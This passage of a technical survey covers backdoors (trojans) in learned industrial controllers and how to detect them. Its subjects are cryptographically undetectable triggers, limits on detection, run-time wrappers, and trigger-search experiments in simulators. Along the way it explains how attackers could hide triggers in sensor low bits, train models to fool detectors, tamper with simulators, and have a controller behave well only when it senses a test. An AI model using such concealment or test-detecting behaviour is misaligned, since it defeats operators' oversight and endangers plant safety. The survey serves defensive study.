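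A secret pattern of exact values is enough to hide a trojan from an operator who can only query the controller. Signatures add protection against people who have read the weights or seen earlier triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues start with the simpler trojan, which has no signature, and any given input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching its *n*-bit secret. After *N* queries, the chance of a hit is at most *N*/2ⁿ. At 1,000 queries a second, trying every possibility takes 12 days for 30 bits, 35 years for 40 bits and 585 million years for 64 bits. The eight-sensor trigger with 5% bands in the previous section amounts to about 35 bits, and a single 144-bit reading can hold a much longer secret.

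Poisoned training data could install a trojan that responds to a secret pattern, but not one that checks a signature. Networks that learn a trigger from data often also respond to near misses, as Hwang and Seok's pixel-search experiments showed, and a tester can use those responses to find the trigger. A trojan that responds only to the exact pattern suggests, as a signature check does, that someone wrote the weights or code directly.

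Memory adds capacity. A controller that remembers past readings could receive 512 bits in four time steps and 19,360 bits in 135.

These totals assume that the attacker controls every bit, as someone who has broken into the network between the sensors and the controller might. Signature bits look random, so if they filled the whole reading, a tank level might go from 12% to 87% in a second, and a simple rate-of-change alarm would catch it. If the operator's plausibility checks leave only the last four bits of each reading free to vary, no reading moves by more than 0.4% of its range, but the attacker still has 48 bits per time step and can send 512 bits in 11 steps.

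Noise reduces the readings' capacity to carry a trigger by masking small changes. The operator can add random noise to the readings, or average the controller's commands over several noisy copies of the same reading. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise. They also note that error-correcting codes would make the trigger less fragile. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, but plausibility checks catch those more easily. Low-pass filtering also reduces the capacity, by limiting how many independent values per minute reach the controller. Both defences have to run in the operator's own equipment, and both make control less precise.

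An attacker who can only disturb the process, by heating a probe or throttling a feed line, can put much less information into the sensor readings. Level, flow and pressure in one vessel depend on each other, so twelve sensors may reflect only four conditions that can be varied independently. If the attacker can hold each of these to within 1% of its range, one settled state carries about 27 bits. A tester who can confine random queries to states the process can reach, and who runs 1,000 a second, would have a 95% chance of hitting a 27-bit trigger within three and a half days. A 512-bit message would take 20 settled states. If the plant needs an hour to settle each time, sending the message would take 20 hours, and the controller would keep pushing the plant back towards its setpoints throughout.

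Only the key holder can produce the trigger for a cryptographic trojan, so somebody has to send it deliberately, and natural conditions such as weather will never activate the trojan. Cryptography does not protect the rare but natural conditions discussed earlier, which *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) calls in-distribution triggers, if the plant can reach them on its own.

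An operator worried about cryptographic triggers should therefore ask which inputs an outsider can write to. Sensors may be the smallest concern, because setpoints from an optimiser, clock times, configuration values and weather forecasts often arrive as noise-free 32-bit numbers, and ten of them carry 320 bits. Rounding the inputs won't make a trigger findable, since twelve 6-bit readings still hold 72 bits. Cutting off outside access to the inputs is more effective, because the attacker then can't deliver the trigger.

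### No detector works against every trojan

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved an impossibility result without using cryptography. Their attacker replaces some of the training data with poisoned samples, and a standard algorithm then trains the model. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean data, which is more than a plant operator usually gets, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned. Anyone who has the weights can compute the answer to any query, so an operator limited to queries cannot do better than this detector.

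The proof gives the detector even more. It sees the entire training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. If there are infinitely many possible data points, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and trojan on which it is wrong half the time, the same as tossing a coin. If the number of possible data points is a finite |*X*|, an error rate of α requires a training set of size *N*, where approximately

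*N* ≥ √(β|*X*| · ln(1/2α))

The quantity β limits how far the clean and poisoned data may overlap. The exact bound has small correction terms. With α at 10% and β at 0.001, the bound is a few dozen samples for a small table of flower measurements and 10⁹⁴² for images of handwritten digits. For the twelve sensors, which have 2¹⁴⁴ possible readings, the same formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ samples, or six trillion years of plant data at one sample a second.

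In the theorem, the detector is fixed first, and the attacker then looks for a trojan that fools it. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that projects the data onto one direction and checks whether the result looks normal. An attacker who knows the direction can shift the poisoned points so that their projection doesn't change. With about half of 150 samples poisoned, the projection still looked normal, although a projection onto another direction might not have.

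The result therefore rules out a universal detector, one that works for every kind of clean data and every trojan without prior information about either, but a good detector for a known type of trojan remains possible. If both the clean and the poisoned distributions are known, detection becomes a standard statistical test, which can be very accurate when the two distributions differ clearly.

Plant operators are somewhere between these extremes. They know that flows must balance and that most of the 2¹⁴⁴ combinations of readings can't occur, so the figure of six trillion years is far too pessimistic for real plant data. They may also care only about payloads that can damage equipment. A detector needs this kind of knowledge, but an attacker can use each assumption to work out what the detector doesn't check.

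### Removing a trojan without finding it

An operator who could make any trojan harmless would not need to know whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is possible for some functions using only queries. The method wraps the suspect model in a program that receives each input, queries the model on other inputs, and works out an answer from the replies.

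In a linear control law, the command is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant. If the controller is supposed to follow such a law, then when the plant sends a reading *x*\*, the wrapper picks two random points on a straight line through *x*\*, so that each point, considered alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. It queries the controller at both points, draws a straight line through the two commands, and extends that line to *x*\*. It repeats this with new pairs and outputs the median result.

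The wrapper never passes *x*\* itself to the controller, so if *x*\* contains a valid signature, the controller doesn't receive it. If the trojan corrupts the commands on 1% of the permitted range, at most 2% of pairs include a corrupted point. The median of 15 pairs can be wrong only if at least eight of them include such a point, and the chance of that is less than two in ten billion.

Averaging over noise does not give this protection against a trojan that corrupts a whole neighbourhood of *x*\*, because the noisy copies all stay in that neighbourhood. The wrapper instead queries the controller at points the attacker cannot predict.

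This method loses accuracy because extending a line to a distant point magnifies any error in the two commands. For *n* inputs, the result is guaranteed to lie within δ of the clean law if the controller was within δ/(20*n*) of it on most inputs and the clean law was itself that close to linear. With twelve sensors, the factor is 240, so holding a valve within 2% of its travel would require the controller to follow a linear law to within 0.008%. A 12-bit valve command moves in steps of 0.024%, so rounding alone would exceed the allowance. A refined version makes the error grow more slowly with *n*, but it helps only slightly at this size and needs trustworthy examples of correct commands.

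The method extends to polynomials of degree *d*, using *d* + 1 points on each line, but the error grows by a factor on the order of (*nd*²)ᵈ. With *n* = 12 sensors, this factor is about 2,300 for a quadratic law and 1.3 million for a cubic one, ignoring constant factors.

For on/off inputs, the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues produces a complete clean model for what they call Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. It could suit pump sequencing or trip logic, but it needs some trustworthy labelled examples and assumes every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is rarely true in a plant.

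Most control laws that an operator would buy a learned controller for fall outside these classes. A PID controller is linear in its three terms, at least until the valve reaches a limit. But an operator who knew that the vendor's law was linear could estimate its 13 coefficients from a modest number of random queries, then run that copy instead of the vendor's controller. The wrapper saves work when a model has thousands of inputs.

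A non-linear law may be nearly linear around one operating point. Suppose it departs from a straight line by 5% of valve travel over the full range, and this departure shrinks with the square of the range's width. The wrapper would then reach the required 0.008% in a region spanning about 4% of each sensor's range. Outside that region, a conventional controller would have to take over. This could work for a steady process, although the learned controller would not be used in the unusual conditions where it might be most useful.

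The wrapper also has to query the controller freely during operation. Fifteen pairs require 30 queries per command. This is trivial for a tower that needs an adjustment every fifteen minutes, as at Yokkaichi, but very demanding for an inverter that acts every 167 microseconds. If the controller has memory, the random queries will corrupt that memory unless the wrapper can restore the controller's state each time.

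In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a different run-time defence, which flags a trigger as it arrives. Their defender uses random samples of the model's behaviour to predict what the model should output on the new input, repeats the prediction with fresh samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output. The paper grants the defender full knowledge of the model, but this strategy needs only the model's outputs.

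The defence's chance of error is proportional to the fraction of inputs on which the trojan changes the output, multiplied by the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can produce. The defence therefore works best when the control law is simple and the trigger is very rare. A rare trigger is hard to hit in advance, but for the same reason it is unlikely to corrupt the samples.

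The analysis covers only yes-or-no outputs and a trigger chosen at random. The defence would fail if the attacker could choose the trigger. The prediction can also take an infeasible amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size.

### Undetectability with the weights in hand

Access to the weights may expose a signature check, and detectors that use the weights have had some success against ordinary trojans. But some trojans provably stay hidden even from someone who reads every parameter.

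Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed such trojans for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the source of those random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. In one case, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the lattice-based version in working code.

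*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a single layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. Industrial controllers rarely meet these conditions. The paper extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers neural networks trained by any method, under two strong assumptions. The first is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which is a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour it came from. The second is that honest vendors also obfuscate their networks before release, for example to protect intellectual property. Otherwise the scrambling itself would reveal the trojan.

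Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use. The result still gives an operator reason to ask for the network as it came out of training, because an obfuscated version would provide the weights without making them much easier to inspect.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee so far. The weights of its trojaned and honest networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell which training method produced them. The trojan makes very different inputs produce nearly identical outputs. A trojaned controller in a plant might then respond to dangerously high pressure with the command for normal pressure.

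The proof requires whole-number inputs, which digital sensors provide. It also requires a random first layer that training never changes and that compresses many inputs into far fewer numbers, and later layers that don't magnify or shrink differences too much. If *n* inputs become *m* numbers, the detectable difference is on the order of √(*m*/*n*), and the attacker's advantage grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*. For twelve sensors compressed to six numbers, the difference is about 0.7 and the advantage about 4, so the trojan would not be concealed and would give the attacker little power. A controller that reads a hundred past values from each sensor has 1,200 inputs and is a more plausible target. An operator with the weights could at least check whether the first layer has this unusual design, and ask the vendor to say who generated its random numbers.

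## Experiments that search for triggers in simulated rollouts

No search can find a cryptographic trojan, but researchers have mostly used training to put trojans into learned controllers, and trained trojans often also respond to inputs close to their triggers. A search program can exploit this in a simulator by trying a sequence of events, scoring how badly the controller performs, and altering the sequence to make the controller perform worse.

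Control engineers use the same technique, called falsification, to find ordinary design errors. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A test consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds, so the program searches over ten numbers. The score is the smallest margin between the car's speed and the limit. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the rule. The program can use the margin to identify the first run as nearly breaking the rule, whereas a pass/fail score would be the same for that run as for any other pass.

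In a plant, the tester would vary setpoints, feed, weather and equipment failures, and might use the margin to a pressure limit as the score. Two groups tested their trojan-search methods on contests between two simulated robots, where the tester chooses the opponent's actions. For the controller under test, the opponent is another source of disturbances.

### Training an opponent to provoke the failure

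Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, tested their search on agents trojaned by a method from *BACKDOORL* (2021). Each agent is a single network that has learned to play to win normally, but to fail as fast as it can after its opponent makes a particular series of movements. The agents are four-legged "ants" or humanoids in a physics simulator, and in the main contest they race towards opposite finish lines. A trojaned humanoid falls over when it sees the trigger movements.

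PolicyCleanse trains a second network to play the opponent. The agent under test stays fixed, and the tester never needs its weights. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant, and its reward at each step is the negative of the agent's reward. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the agent's rewards. The pause is needed because a triggered agent takes time to fail, and Guo and colleagues found that its total reward became a reliable sign of failure only after about 40 steps.

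The opponent earns 1,000 points if the agent has failed by the end of the pause and loses 1,000 otherwise. A humanoid fails by falling. An ant fails if the total reward is at least four robust standard deviations worse than the median of 500 runs against a passive opponent. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the opponent, and the cycle repeats. Running 2,500 cycles took about six hours on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card.

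The starting position affects whether a trigger works, so Guo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 500 random seeds, each of which fixes the starting conditions. They tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each game. Within 2,000 cycles, the search found a working trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, and it found none in the clean agents. If seeds are independent, the miss-probability formula implies that a 95% chance of catching the trojan requires 25 seeds for ants and seven for humanoids. Guo and colleagues also report that three seeds were enough to catch every trojaned agent. At a rate of 11.6%, three seeds would miss the trojan 69% of the time, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless the low rate comes only from the milder payloads in the test, which made the agent stand still or move at random.

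Guo and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method by weakening the payload until the search no longer found it, and they succeeded in all four games. The weakened trojans were at least 19.6% less effective and took 14% to 59% more steps to make the agent fail. In three of the games, the weakened trojans did hardly any harm. The researchers conclude that attackers have little reason to use such trojans, partly because a slow failure gives people time to step in. This makes sense for a wrestling match, but in a plant, a payload that wastes a few per cent of the steam for a year could do a lot of damage and be mistaken for fouling.

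### Searching a tree of moves

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replaced the second network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. Each branch of the tree is one possible next action by the opponent. Because the actions are continuous, a branching point has infinitely many of them, and the program has to choose which to try. One round goes like this:

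1. The program follows the tree of sequences tried so far down to one of its ends.
2. It picks a new action there. With a set probability it picks at random from the whole range. Otherwise it picks at random from the actions that lie closer to the best one tried so far than to any other.
3. It simulates the contest onwards to a fixed depth, with the agent under test responding as usual.
4. It adds up the agent's rewards with the sign reversed and credits the total to every action on the path. Each action keeps the best total found below it, not the average, so a single disastrous sequence stands out among many harmless ones.

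After many rounds, the program replays the highest-scoring sequences and accepts those that reliably reproduce the failure. It requires no training or access to the controller's weights, but it must be able to return to earlier points in a run. A tester who can't restore the controller's state has to replay every sequence from the beginning.

Chen and colleagues tested ten trojaned agents in each environment. Each search method got 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 episodes, or rollouts, per seed. Besides the ant and the humanoid, they used a simulated mobile phone network in which a learned controller assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. One malicious phone sends crafted measurements, and a trigger counts as found if another phone with a stable signal loses its connection. These trojans came in three grades, according to how readily the trigger activated them. The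 table gives the share of seeds on which each method found at least one valid trigger:

| Trojaned controller | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Phone network, most responsive | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Phone network, moderately responsive | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Phone network, least responsive | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

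The tree search also found triggers in fewer simulated steps, averaging 46 on Humanoid and 384 on Ant, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. The comparison slightly disadvantages PolicyCleanse, which reached about 80% on Humanoid with 3,000 episodes in its original paper. More episodes might not close the much wider gap on the least responsive network trojans.

Even the tree search missed those trojans on about a quarter of seeds. Two independent seeds would raise the detection rate from 0.735 to 0.93. But the results varied considerably (standard deviation 0.178), so some of these trojans are probably much harder to find than others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and recommend repeating it with several seeds.

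Detection also depended on how much harm the payload could do. Phones close to a base station had such strong signals that the trojan's effect was difficult to see. For distant phones, Plan2Cleanse had a detection rate of 0.72 and PolicyCleanse had a rate of 0.40. An operator could therefore start the search with the simulated process near its limits, where a bad command has visible consequences.

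The search found no triggers in clean models in any of the environments. It also raised no false alarms in a separate test of 100,000 episodes with random noise added to the rewards. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 episodes, which would mean roughly a 3% chance of a false alarm in a search of 1,000 episodes. This is low enough for an operator who would re-examine any alarm before rejecting a controller.

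### Why random search does well on Ant

Random search found the Ant trojans almost as often as PolicyCleanse did, with rates of 0.586 and 0.595 respectively. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ant's more constrained movements, which give random actions a fair chance of activating the trojan. The ant has eight joint commands, while the humanoid has 17. If each command had an independent 50% chance of being close enough to the trigger, all eight would match once in 256 tries on average, and all 17 once in 131,072.

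The acceptance rule may also have helped. On Humanoid a trigger counted only if the agent fell, but on Ant any sufficiently large loss of reward was enough. The rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because clean Ant agents produced no valid triggers under it.

The miss-probability formula converts these rates into a chance per rollout. A rate of 0.586 over 1,000 episodes corresponds to about one hit in 1,100 rollouts, and a rate of 0.030 to about one in 33,000. A tester would need about 3,400 random rollouts for a 95% chance of activating an average Ant trojan, and about 98,000 for the same chance with an average Humanoid trojan. Random rollouts are worth running first because they are easy to set up and run in parallel, and they provide a baseline for judging whether a more sophisticated search is worth the extra effort.

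### Hard-coded triggers

The triggers Plan2Cleanse found approximated the real ones. On Humanoid, their average distance from the true trigger was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for ordinary movements. The search succeeded because the trained agents also responded to sequences that resembled the trigger.

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested what happens without that tolerance. They hard-coded the same kinds of trojan as a condition in the program that switches to a separate failing policy when the trigger appears. PolicyCleanse's average ROC-AUC for telling triggered time steps from normal ones fell from 0.718 on the trained trojans to 0.503 on the hard-coded ones, about chance level. Guo and Huang explain that a hard-coded trojan bypasses the learned parameters, so methods that search for the trigger by optimisation have no signal to follow. They did not include Plan2Cleanse in the comparison,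 but it would probably do worse on hard-coded trojans too, because a tree search that gets the same score for every miss is not much better than random search.

According to *BACKDOORL*, a user can spot an odd structure in a program but not a trojan hidden in a network's parameters. An operator who distrusts the vendor but has only black-box access can see neither the program nor the parameters, and a vendor that writes the controller's software can easily add a condition to it.

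PolicyGuard works as an alarm during operation. It fits a statistical model to 20,000 rollouts of the suspect agent in an environment without triggers, then flags actions that differ from those in the rollouts. Its average ROC-AUC on hard-coded trojans was 0.868 for triggers placed in the agent's image input and 0.878 for triggers made of an opponent's movements. However, it can only raise the alarm once the payload has started. In one test on two Atari games, it caught 75% to 80% of the triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of the normal ones. At that rate, a controller that acts every fifteen minutes would produce about ten false alarms a day, and one that acts every second would produce about 8,600.

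### A trigger zone at the charging station

Younesi and colleagues studied a wheeled robot with a trojan that activates when the robot enters a 20 by 20 centimetre zone around its charging station, so a test triggers the trojan only if the robot enters that zone. One version of the payload stops the wheels and the other multiplies their speed by ten.

The paper's plots of the robot's path cover roughly 8 by 3.5 metres, so the zone takes up about 1/700 of the plotted area. A tester would need to query the controller at about 2,100 random positions for a 95% chance of hitting the zone, which would take two seconds at 1,000 queries a second. But the controller also takes the robot's heading and destination as inputs. If the trigger required a heading within a particular 10-degree range and a destination within an equally small zone, the tester would need about 53 million queries, which would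 take 15 hours.

A realistic test run would find the zone without any search, because the robot visits the charger regularly to recharge and to correct errors in its estimated position, and any test that includes docking enters the zone. The tester would still need to check for charging current. In the simulation with the stopping payload, the robot halted about nine centimetres from the charging point, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether it had returned to the charger's vicinity.

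Younesi and colleagues also measured how much the trojan altered wheel speeds outside the zone. The average deviation, as a fraction of the range of multipliers used in training, was 0.011 for the stopping version, whose range was 0 to 1, and 0.034 for the speeding version, whose range was apparently 1 to 10. The trojan therefore changed wheel speeds outside the zone by an average of about 1% in the stopping version and 31% in the speeding version. The plots show a multiplier close to 1 for most of the run, so much of the 31% probably comes from a few moments, such as the approach to the zone.

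A 1% change would be very hard to notice, because the clean network was a copy of a conventional controller and its accumulated tracking error was already 5.5% higher than the original's. A 31% change should be noticeable, but only if the tester looks at speeds, because the trojan multiplies both wheel speeds by the same factor and the robot still follows the same curve.

The conventional controller's commands depend only on where the destination lies relative to the robot, which suggests another possible test, although nobody has tried it on this trojan. Moving both by the same amount should leave the wheel speeds almost unchanged, and a trojan tied to a fixed location would break this rule. The operator could check the rule with pairs of queries, without a clean controller for comparison. A plant engineer may know similar rules, such as that the calendar date should not affect a valve command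 if all the readings are the same. To detect the trojan, a query must still fall in the trigger zone or pick up leakage that exceeds the network's ordinary errors.

### Looking for shifts in the choice of actions

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look for leakage directly, without searching for a trigger. Many game-playing agents output a probability for each available action. Yu and colleagues argue that a trojaned agent has to skew these probabilities slightly, even when no trigger is present, so that the payload will activate reliably. At each step they calculate a drift score:

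*D* = ½ Σₖ ((*p*ₖ − *μ*ₖ) / *σ*ₖ)²

Here *p*ₖ is the probability the agent gives to action *k*, and *μ*ₖ and *σ*ₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose clean runs give "left" an average probability of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An agent that gives it 0.45 is three standard deviations above the mean, which adds 4.5 to the score.

BehaviorGuard scores each run by combining its average drift with the share of steps whose drift is unusual. It flags runs that score above the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty raises a false alarm. The ROC-AUC was above 0.90 on all four Atari games and between 0.96 and 0.98 on three two-player contests. For the contests, Yu and colleagues added a measure of how abruptly the drift changes, because an agent's behaviour in these also varies with its opponent. Without that measure, the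 ROC-AUC in the contests was 0.80 to 0.84. Trojans made the scores more spread out in the Atari games but more concentrated in a contest, so a tester can't assume in advance which pattern to look for.

This method would be hard to use in a plant for two reasons. First, it needs action probabilities, and a controller that outputs a valve position gives only a single number. Yu and colleagues describe their two-player contests as a continuous-action setting, but their published formula sums over discrete actions there too, and they leave extending the drift constraint to continuous-action policies for future work. Second, the method needs statistics from clean runs. An operator with no controller known to be clean would have to calibrate the method on the suspect one. Any drift that was always present would then become part of the baseline, and the method could detect only a change after the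 trigger.

### Payloads and triggers that a search can miss

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse can find only payloads that lower the reward they measure. Yu and colleagues point out that rewards can look normal while a trojan is active. They tested defences against an attack that limits changes to the reward. Two methods that rely on abnormal rewards restored 64% and 72% of the lost performance, while BehaviorGuard, which ignores rewards, restored all of it.

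An operator can reduce this problem by choosing what to measure. Chen and colleagues allow any rule that defines an unwanted outcome, such as the fall in Humanoid, to replace the reward. A plant operator might run separate searches for the lowest pressure margin, the highest steam consumption, the most valve movement and the worst product quality. A payload that slowly wears out a bearing would still go undetected if the simulator doesn't model wear.

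A low score doesn't prove there is a trojan, either. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that random attacks alone could cut the performance of learned power-grid controllers by more than 70%, with no trojan involved. The clean agents in the trojan experiments gave no false alarms, but a clean plant controller may be as fragile as those grid controllers. The search would then keep finding ordinary weaknesses, and the operator would have to fix or exclude each one before the search could reach a trojan.

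The trigger must also be something the search can vary. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes camera-guided arms that sort screws and pack parts normally until a common workshop object appears on the bench, and then drop what they are carrying. In the best cases, the trojaned arms completed all ten normal runs and carried out the payload in all ten triggered runs. A simulator without that object in its library could not activate the trojan. Similarly, a search over feed and temperature can't find a trigger that depends on the controller's clock or on a configuration value.

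A search can find a trojan using sequences shorter than its full trigger. Plan2Cleanse searched sequences of only ten steps on Humanoid, although the default trigger in *BACKDOORL* is 25 steps long. The trained trojans responded to much less than the full trigger, which a hard-coded condition would not do.

### The simulator's quality and origin

A sequence that activates a trojan in simulation may not activate it in the plant, and vice versa. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested trojans on a TurtleBot3, a small physical robot. An attacker controls only some of the robot's sensor readings, and variation in the others makes a fixed trigger less reliable. If a tester's simulator holds one of those other readings at a value that blocks the trigger, the search will find nothing, however many episodes it runs. Varying those readings guards against this but makes the search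 larger.

Chen and colleagues say that the part of their method that corrects actions during operation tolerates moderate simulator errors. That part looks only a few steps ahead, whereas errors in a long rollout have more time to grow. An operator can at least check the simulator against recorded plant data before relying on it. This check is especially important for start-ups, trips and other unusual conditions that a trigger might use, but those conditions also have the least data.

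*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that a malicious developer can put trojans into agents by subtly altering the mechanics of the simulator where the agents train. The trojans carried over to real robots. An honest vendor that trains in a tampered simulator can therefore supply a trojaned controller without knowing it.

If the operator then tests the controller in the same simulator, the person who planted the trojan also controls the test and can leave out the trigger condition or limit the inputs so that no sequence reaches it. A controller might also be able to recognise a simulator, for example from noise-free readings, and behave well whenever it runs in one. At the Fadhili gas plant, one company built the simulator, trained the agents and evaluated them. A search in that simulator could reveal an ordinary fault but would provide little evidence about whether the company itself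 had planted a trojan. The operator needs a simulator from an independent source, with realistic noise and delays, and a way to connect the vendor's actual controller to it.

### From games to a plant

The size of the search is not the main obstacle. If a tester can change six plant inputs once an hour for eight hours, a sequence has 48 numbers. Plan2Cleanse handled sequences of 170 numbers on Humanoid (17 joint commands over ten steps) and 480 on Ant. Ten seeds with 1,000 eight-hour rollouts each would cover 80,000 hours of plant time, or about nine years. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant would need 80 hours, and ten copies in parallel would need eight. The tester also needs only query access, which suits equipment such as solar inverters, whose internal control loops are often trade secrets, according to *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based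 Power Systems Operations* (2021).

Nobody appears to have published a trojan-detection test on a process-plant controller, so it is unknown whether a trojan in one would give the search any feedback to follow. The phone network is the closest setting to a plant where researchers have both planted trojans and searched for them, because its controller also reads measurements from equipment it doesn't control. The experiments on industrial robot arms tested attacks, and Younesi and colleagues didn't test a detector on their robot.

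The closest plant model is a steam condenser with a neural-network controller, a standard benchmark in falsification research that contains no trojan. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018), two of four search methods needed an average of 62 and 87 simulations to make it fail. The other two averaged exactly 600, which was presumably the limit, so they probably never succeeded. The condenser was also among the hardest problems in a 2023 falsification competition. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) left it out of its comparison because at most one of the competing programs had made it fail. Since good search programs can miss an ordinary failure in this five-state model, a search that finds no trigger is not strong evidence that a controller has no trojan.

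Newer tools may do better on ordinary failures. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose test inputs, using the signal names and the results of earlier runs. This method needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six requirements it typically succeeded on the first simulation, because names such as "throttle" and "speed" suggest what to try. Plant signals also have informative names, but these would help less with a trigger chosen because no engineer would think of trying it.

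To measure how well a search works on its own process, an operator could commission a few controllers with known trojans, trained on the same simulator, and count how many the search finds. Some of the triggers should be hard-coded, because a detection rate measured only on trained triggers would be too high.

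## Black-box tests built for classifiers, and how far they carry over

Researchers built most black-box trojan detectors for image classifiers. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, or sometimes only the label of the most likely class. A typical trojan makes it assign one class, the target class, to any picture that contains a small pattern. The tester can therefore try each possible target class, search for a small pattern that produces it, and see the payload in a single output, none of which is possible with a plant controller.

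### Ten queries and a second classifier

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes MNTD, a method that detects trojans without searching for the trigger. The tester trains thousands of reference models for the same task, half of them clean and half trojaned with randomly chosen triggers and target classes. The tester then gives every reference model the same ten inputs, joins each model's ten answers into one list of numbers, and trains a second network to tell from that list whether a model is clean or trojaned.

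The ten inputs start as random noise. Because the tester owns the reference models and can compute gradients through them, training can also adjust the inputs so that the models' outputs best separate the two groups. From the suspect model, the tester needs only the outputs for the ten finished inputs, but these must be probabilities and not just labels.

Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 reference models at about 12 seconds each, which took 14 hours on one graphics card. Testing a suspect model then took under three milliseconds. The average ROC-AUC was 0.97 across pictures, speech, text and smart-meter data. The reference models didn't have to be very accurate. On a set of small photographs, they were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the suspect models.

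An attacker who knows the second network and the ten queries can train a trojaned model to score as clean, and in the experiments this always worked. Xu and colleagues then gave the second network random parameters and tuned only the queries. Against an attacker who knows the method but not those parameters, the ROC-AUC was between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task.

### Reconstructing the trigger

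For each class, other detectors look for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign any picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably a trojan's target.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, trained a generative network to produce likely triggers and called the method black-box. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also classes it as black-box, assuming unlimited queries. But Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, point out that training the generator requires the suspect model's parameters, so an operator without the weights may not be able to use the method.

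Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, removed that requirement. Their method, B3D, minimises a sum of two terms for each class:

(error in reaching the class, summed over clean pictures) + λ · (size of the trigger)

The weight λ sets how strongly the search prefers small triggers. A tester with access to the model's weights could compute which way to change the trigger. B3D estimates this direction by querying the model with random variations of the current trigger, then moves towards the ones that score better. Each step therefore takes one query per variation per clean picture, and the search is run for every class. The method needs class probabilities, since a small change in the trigger usually leaves the label as it was. Dong and colleagues tested 572 classifiers on three sets of pictures and reported accuracy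 similar to that of detectors that use the weights.

AEVA needs only the classifier's output labels. For each class, it takes pictures from the other classes and computes the small change that pushes each one into the class being tested. If that class is a trojan's target, the change tends to concentrate on the trigger's pixels and produce a sharp peak. About 47% of the peaks for trojaned classes were no higher than those for clean ones, so AEVA keeps the highest peak from several pictures. With six pictures, the chance that all six peaks are that low is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

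Using only labels requires many queries. AEVA needs 40 clean pictures per class, and each gradient estimate takes 200 samples. For a ten-class model, one estimate for every picture from the nine other classes would take 72,000 queries, and repeating this for all ten classes would take 720,000. AEVA correctly identified 92% to 97% of trojaned models and 95% to 99% of clean ones. It failed when the trigger was at least 14 by 14 pixels (about 5% of the picture), and was reliable only with fewer than three target classes out of ten.

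### Rare events and simulated annealing

*REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) treats a trigger as a rare event and searches for it by importance splitting. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) had already used this method, taken from reliability engineering, to test whether a network's failure probability is below a critical level.

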